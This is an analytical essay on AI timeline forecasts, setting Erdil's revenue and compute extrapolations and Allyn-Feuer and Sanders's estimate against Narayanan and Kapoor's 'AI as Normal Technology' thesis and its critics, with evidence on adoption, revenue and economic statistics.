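Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected such objections. They recalled that the forecaster Nate Silver once gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six coin flips, although a candidate who had survived five rounds would clearly have better than even odds in the sixth. They said they had avoided this mistake by assuming that a world close to AGI would build factories much faster than we do today, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war. The only technology they required was the transistor.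 They also ran the same calculation for 2100 and got 41%, which they took as evidence that the method isn't rigged.

The 41% estimate shows that the method can produce a large number, but it doesn't resolve the objection about overlap, because it came from raising nearly every factor and dropping the one about fast learning.

They compared AI that speeds up its own development to the steam engine. Steam engines helped to mine the coal that fuelled more steam engines, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1% a year in the 1700s. They added that money, not a shortage of clever people, limits research on chips and AI. This explains why a few more researchers would make little difference, but it is less convincing for AI researchers that can be copied at will.

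They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a foundation. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45%. The paper was not one of the six winners chosen from 135 submissions, according to Schukraft (2023) in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The judges were open to skeptics, since one of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect advanced AI within 30 years. But Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, so the result is weak evidence about whether the paper's estimate was right.

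### Twenty trillion dollars

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, asked how much revenue the AI industry would have once it had automated all remote work, a target that leaves out robots and most of the physical economy. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or some $7.4 trillion a year. The United States makes up about a quarter of the world economy, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

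Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the industry. The world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's AI processors in 2024. If revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach the $20 trillion threshold in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 Nvidia's growth had looked more linear, adding about $20 billion of annual revenue each quarter. At that pace, revenue would take centuries to reach the threshold, a forecast Erdil thought far too pessimistic.

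He preferred a curve between the two, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with every doubling. If the first doubling takes nine months, the seventh takes more than six years, and all seven take about twenty. His precedent was the internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after adjusting for inflation it doubled at most twice more in the next 25 years. His median estimate for the time until remote work is automated was 20 years, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

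The threshold may be too high because it assumes that AI would earn about as much as the workers it replaced. If competition drove the price down to a tenth of their wages, AI could do the same work for $2 trillion, more than three doublings earlier. Erdil would probably answer that chips will be too scarce for prices to fall that far, and the rising rent for H100s supports this.

So far, revenue has grown faster than Erdil expected. In April 2025 he put the whole industry's revenue at "low tens of billions of dollars" a year. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were on course for more than $200 billion by December. Their combined revenue had been growing eightfold a year, or doubling every four months. If the next doubling takes six months and growth then slows as Erdil predicted, revenue would go from $200 billion to $20 trillion in about eleven years, reaching that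 level in 2038 instead of 2045.

It is harder to tell whether Nvidia's own sales will have doubled twice between 2024 and 2026. Wiblin puts the industry's investment in AI at perhaps $600 billion for 2026, and Nvidia would need to receive about two thirds of that. The fastest growth also can't last, since Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028 if it kept growing at its early 2026 pace.

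Erdil also saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise in AI revenue per chip before AI had automated much of the economy. In 2025 AI brought in only about $10,000 a year for each H100 or its equivalent, close to the average person's share of world output, and that figure had not grown since ChatGPT appeared. Since he wrote, revenue has grown perhaps tenfold and computing capacity about sixfold. Each chip therefore earns more than it did, but nowhere near the hundreds of times more that would show AI far outperforming human workers.

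### How much computing is a brain worth?

Erdil's other calculation is about inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. He assumed that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, because its advantage over them shrinks as it takes on tasks that brains do well. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at looking things up and writing a report.

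If present trends continue, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 FLOP in twenty years. If the world then spent $10 trillion a year on computing, it would get 3 × 10^33 FLOP a year, or about 10^26 FLOP per second. Erdil assumed that a brain is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP per second, so eight billion brains come to about 10^25 FLOP per second. AI would then have about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

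His figure for one brain is 100,000 to a million times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. On his figure, $10 trillion a year would run 100 billion artificial workers at $100 each, while on theirs it would run between 100,000 and a million, at $10 million to $100 million each. The Nvidia chips in the world's data centers at the end of 2024 already matched four million brains by his estimate, but only 4 to 40 by theirs.

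Nobody has measured how much computing it takes to match a brain, but the higher estimate is hard to reconcile with what AI now does on modest numbers of chips. If Erdil's lower estimate is right, a single H100 could match a brain for $2.50 an hour in 2023, so the $25 condition was already met and the 0.4% probability would rise to 2.5%. The two forecasts agree on a long wait partly by accident, since accepting Erdil's estimate would remove the biggest obstacle in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast.

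Erdil's calculation also allows for far more computing power than it would take to match remote workers, who are a minority. If they are one person in ten, matching them would take about 10^24 FLOP per second, a hundredth of what his $10 trillion buys. Capacity that triples every year would reach that level around the end of 2029. It may not keep tripling, given how slowly chipmakers are adding machines, and having the computing power doesn't mean having software that can do the jobs. Even so, 2045 looks late as a date for having enough chips.

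### Can AI speed up its own development?

Both forecasts would fail in a software-only singularity, where AI writes better AI software, which makes it a better researcher, and progress keeps accelerating without matching growth in chips. Erdil thinks this unlikely. He argues that a researcher's job is full of messy detail, so automating it should be about as hard as automating remote work in general. New ideas need testing, and tests need chips, so a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for the same computers. Many of the best ideas also work only at large scale, so small experiments can't find them.

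He called these arguments "not very strong". He gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in algorithms would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of chips no more than doubled.

People who expect a takeoff reply that AI companies could automate their own work before everyone else's. They could use scarce chips to run a small number of very fast and very good AI researchers, who would choose better experiments and waste less computing. Erdil's bottleneck also requires companies today to be close to the point where more thinking stops helping. That would be a strange coincidence, because nobody set the number of human researchers with that limit in mind.

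AI companies' own figures suggest that their research is being automated sooner than most other work. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is rough. The success rate of OpenAI's models on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but it varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If some parts of the job remain hard to automate, people will still be the bottleneck there.

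None of this amounts to a tenfold acceleration. Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks has risen two to three times faster since September 2024 than before, according to Wiblin. Computing capacity was also growing rapidly throughout, which fits Erdil's view that software and chips advance together. His claim that AI research would be about as hard to automate as remote work in general has held up less well.

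### Forecasters who changed their minds

Erdil's 20 years was already a large revision. Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, recorded three median estimates of the time until AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra 13, and Erdil 40. Erdil gave even odds that forecasts based on computing power captured most of what mattered. If they did, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but if they didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a very long wait. His median was therefore long mainly because he doubted forecasts of this kind, and less because he had identified an obstacle.

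Many of Erdil's colleagues at Epoch, including Matthew Barnett, expected a shorter wait. Fortune reported in 2025 that Barnett and Erdil were joining Epoch's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu at Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work and estimates the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year. Erdil was joining even though he believed that goal was decades away.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (April 2026) charted fifteen forecasts and listed Besiroglu and Erdil last, after the Metaculus community. Besiroglu moved to a later date between 2023 and 2025, while most of the others moved to earlier ones. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

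AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises its author's estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

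These forecasters focus mostly on programming and AI research, and other remote work may take longer. For *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an Epoch AI researcher gave an AI agent tasks from their own work. The agent built a working web page for an economic model, but the page had so many errors and missing parts that it was useless. The researcher estimated a 10% chance that AI would get this right on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.

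## How fast can an economy adopt capable AI?

Even if chips were plentiful and an AI could do any remote job for a few dollars an hour, firms would still have to learn what they can trust it with and reorganize their work around it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect this to take decades. Hanson makes a similar economic argument but, unlike them, also gives a date for human-level AI.

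Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025, and they describe what they see as the median outcome without attaching probabilities to it. Their thesis doesn't depend on progress stalling. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they warned that anyone who had come to agree with them because of that disappointment might not have understood their argument.

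### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Researchers first invent a method, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and eventually organizations, laws and habits change to make the most of them. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage, some factors that slow it and a way to measure its progress.

| Stage | Example | Brakes | Measure |
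|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Turning a capable model into a reliable product | Studies of how much a product helps its users |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Time to learn; safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Reorganizing firms; changing laws and norms | Economic statistics |

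The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers often find out what to fix only when people use a product. *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but they need it on real roads, and that has taken over two decades. Some problems are hard to foresee in a lab. Waymo's cars, for example, once gathered in a parking lot reserved for idle vehicles and honked at one another in the middle of the night.

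Other work also depends on knowledge that is missing from training data. New employees learn from colleagues how an office does things, and much of this is never written down. Firms keep other knowledge secret. Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, and finding it means testing a drug or an economic policy on people. Societies will limit how fast that happens.

### Forty years of electric factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* relies on the history of electrification, which took about 40 years to raise productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The first owners to buy electric motors mostly replaced the engine and kept the shaft, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

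The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of wherever the shaft could reach them. But this meant rebuilding factories that still worked, and they had to learn a new way to lay out a plant.

The parallel with factory electrification is imperfect because offices have no drive shafts to replace. Critics of "AI as Normal Technology" prefer to compare AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which caught on within years. But fast adoption may not bring fast growth, since the internet also spread quickly and, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, barely affected GDP. A firm that uses AI to produce ten times as many contracts or drug candidates still needs someone to check them, and it may have to change who does what before it gains much.

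### Does safety really slow adoption?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI adoption lags by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

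The same example also shows that adoption can be fast. The tool's failures show why hospitals should have been slow to adopt it, but many weren't. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017. It needed no review by the Food and Drug Administration, and no formal system monitored how well it worked across sites. Researchers at the University of Michigan assessed it only after their own hospital had started using it.

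Hospitals now seem to be moving faster still. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter article, describes an AI note-taking system at Kaiser that covers forty hospitals in eight states, and twelve new AI tools at the hospital chain Providence in a single month. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2026) warns that patients, who are often the first to notice harm, usually can't see these tools. Note-taking is less risky than diagnosis, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat high-stakes tasks separately. But they seem to overestimate how much safety concerns slow adoption where the law doesn't require approval in advance.

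### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, will neither be unmistakable when it arrives nor change the world at once. They thought it wasn't crazy to describe o3, an OpenAI model from that spring, as AGI, but saw no reason for businesses to act differently because of the label.

They find every type of definition of AGI inadequate. A system can pass a set of tests and still fail at real work. Whether a system meets OpenAI's old definition, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, depends on the world as well as the system. For example, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run experiments on patients. On the question of sudden effects, they point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged under 3%, and that the period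 was remarkable because growth continued for decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence, or capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it receives, from power, which is the ability to change the world. People today have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more control over their surroundings. Amodei's description of "powerful AI" includes capabilities such as proving theorems, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which depend on what people allow. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can keep control of very capable systems by limiting what the systems are allowed to do.

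People may not choose to do so, however. Andon Labs gave an AI agent a budget and the authority to hire staff for its Stockholm café, although the agent couldn't keep track of its bread orders. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that badly controlled AI loses money, as the café did, and that businesses will learn from this. That argument works for mistakes that show up in the accounts, but it is less reassuring about rare, serious mistakes or about a company that gains from taking risks while other people suffer the harm.

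### How the position has developed

By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling the core of their thesis "a very weak claim". The claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects. They also noted that in 2021 Kokotajlo had predicted AI's technical progress remarkably well but its social effects less well.

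Kokotajlo later co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025, both groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They also expected most existing benchmarks to become too easy soon, but agreed that AI might still fail to reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029.

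Both groups predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem refuted this about six months after they made the prediction. The failure counts against both groups, but it concerns capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the less important part of their argument.

In February 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, carried a paper on measuring the reliability of AI agents and an essay on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. In his July keynote at ICML, a machine learning conference, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He and Kapoor had already granted in May 2025 that self-improvement might bring some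 sudden effects, and in the joint statement they were quoted as saying that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. But Narayanan said he was "not particularly losing sleep" over it. In October he appeared on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a *New York Times* podcast, in an episode called *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a title taken from the distinction between capability and power.

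### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, accepts that diffusion is hard. But in *My AI Opinions*, he argues that a company adopting computers had to hire technicians and security experts, whereas an AGI could do that work itself. The day after a firm signed a contract, the AI would start connecting itself to the firm's systems and planning how to train the staff.

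Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be drop-in replacements for workers, because firms would still need to test them carefully and fit them into existing work. This argument is convincing for current agents, but much less so for an AI that learns a job as well as a good new employee, because firms already know how to take on new employees. A few bold companies might also adopt such an AI early and drive cautious competitors out of business, much as Uber did by disregarding taxi laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability and regulation to restrain such companies. Alexander agrees that regulation is the main reason adoption might take more than ten years, but notes that it has delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

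He also argues that AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults surveyed had used generative AI, compared with 20% within three years for the PC. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that most people in the survey rarely used AI.

Alexander's numbers are closer to theirs than his reputation suggests. He gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds that it will actually do half of them within ten years after that. Adding the medians gives a rough estimate of 2044, almost two decades after the essay. His most likely scenario is faster, with more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s.

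The deeper disagreement is about what happens inside the labs in the meantime. Alexander's median estimate is that AI will outdo the greatest human geniuses in most fields four years after AGI, so he expects superhuman AI before ordinary firms have finished adopting AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending in models that make today's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant.

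Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even if invention sped up, innovation and diffusion would still move at human speed, and AI research itself would run short of computing power and real-world data. The AI Futures Project's blog argues against the need for so much data. According to a commenter's paraphrase on the project's site, teenagers learn to drive within hours because people learn efficiently, so a sufficiently efficient AI could skip the decades of road trials. But teenagers have spent many years seeing and moving about before their first lesson, so the comparison overstates how efficiently people learn.

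Mathematics is a better example for the critics. OpenAI's autumn results changed what mathematicians know, and universities didn't have to reorganize first. A discovery in computer security or AI research could also matter before most firms have adopted AI. New drugs would still need trials, though, and new materials would need factories.

Economists are also divided. More than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far more quickly. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* accepts that a transformation is likely or certain, but singles out the claim about speed as very strong.

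### Many users, few signs in the statistics

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), up from over 800 million a year earlier. Lee Vinsel describes the way people are adopting AI as so normal that it is boring in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026).

The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all work hours. It put the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour with AI produced about 25% more. Use has surely deepened since then. But if AI came to assist 20% of work hours and made each of them 50% more productive, national output per hour would rise by 10%. Over a decade, that would add about one percentage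 point a year to growth, which would be a major boom but still within the normal range.

A job can also survive after AI becomes good at its main tasks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out in his slides that radiology is projected to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular skill. Hinton's advice was clearly premature, but the projection could also be wrong.

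National statistics still show no large effect of AI on GDP or, as Brynjolfsson noted, on the total number of jobs. This fits the normal technology view but barely favors it over AI 2027, which also predicted that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029.

### What would count against the thesis?

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological". If it means only that effects depend on deployment, Alexander believes it too, and almost nothing could refute it. Their forecast that the effects will take decades is easier to refute. In the joint statement, they accepted that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if strong AGI is developed and deployed by about 2035.

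The word "deployed" weakens the test, since a lab might build strong AGI in 2031 and few firms might be using it by 2035. A better test is their claim that nobody can develop strong AGI in a lab, because it must learn from long contact with the real world. If a company trained a system that could learn unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a capable person, without years of feedback from workplaces, their explanation for slow progress would be wrong even if adoption were still slow. They could also name a rate of economic growth as a test. Several years of 10% growth before 2035 would be very hard to reconcile with "decades", while 3% would not. They also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, but that is too far off to be much use as a test.

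Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower predictions could be proven wrong sooner. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. In a controlled 2025 study, GPT-4 won most debates against human opponents when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade, but winning a debate falls well short of getting someone to act against their interests. On forecasting, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had outperformed the median member of the public, and it projects that they will match superforecasters by mid-2027. To disprove the forecasting prediction, the models would then have to clearly outperform trained forecasters, including those working in teams.
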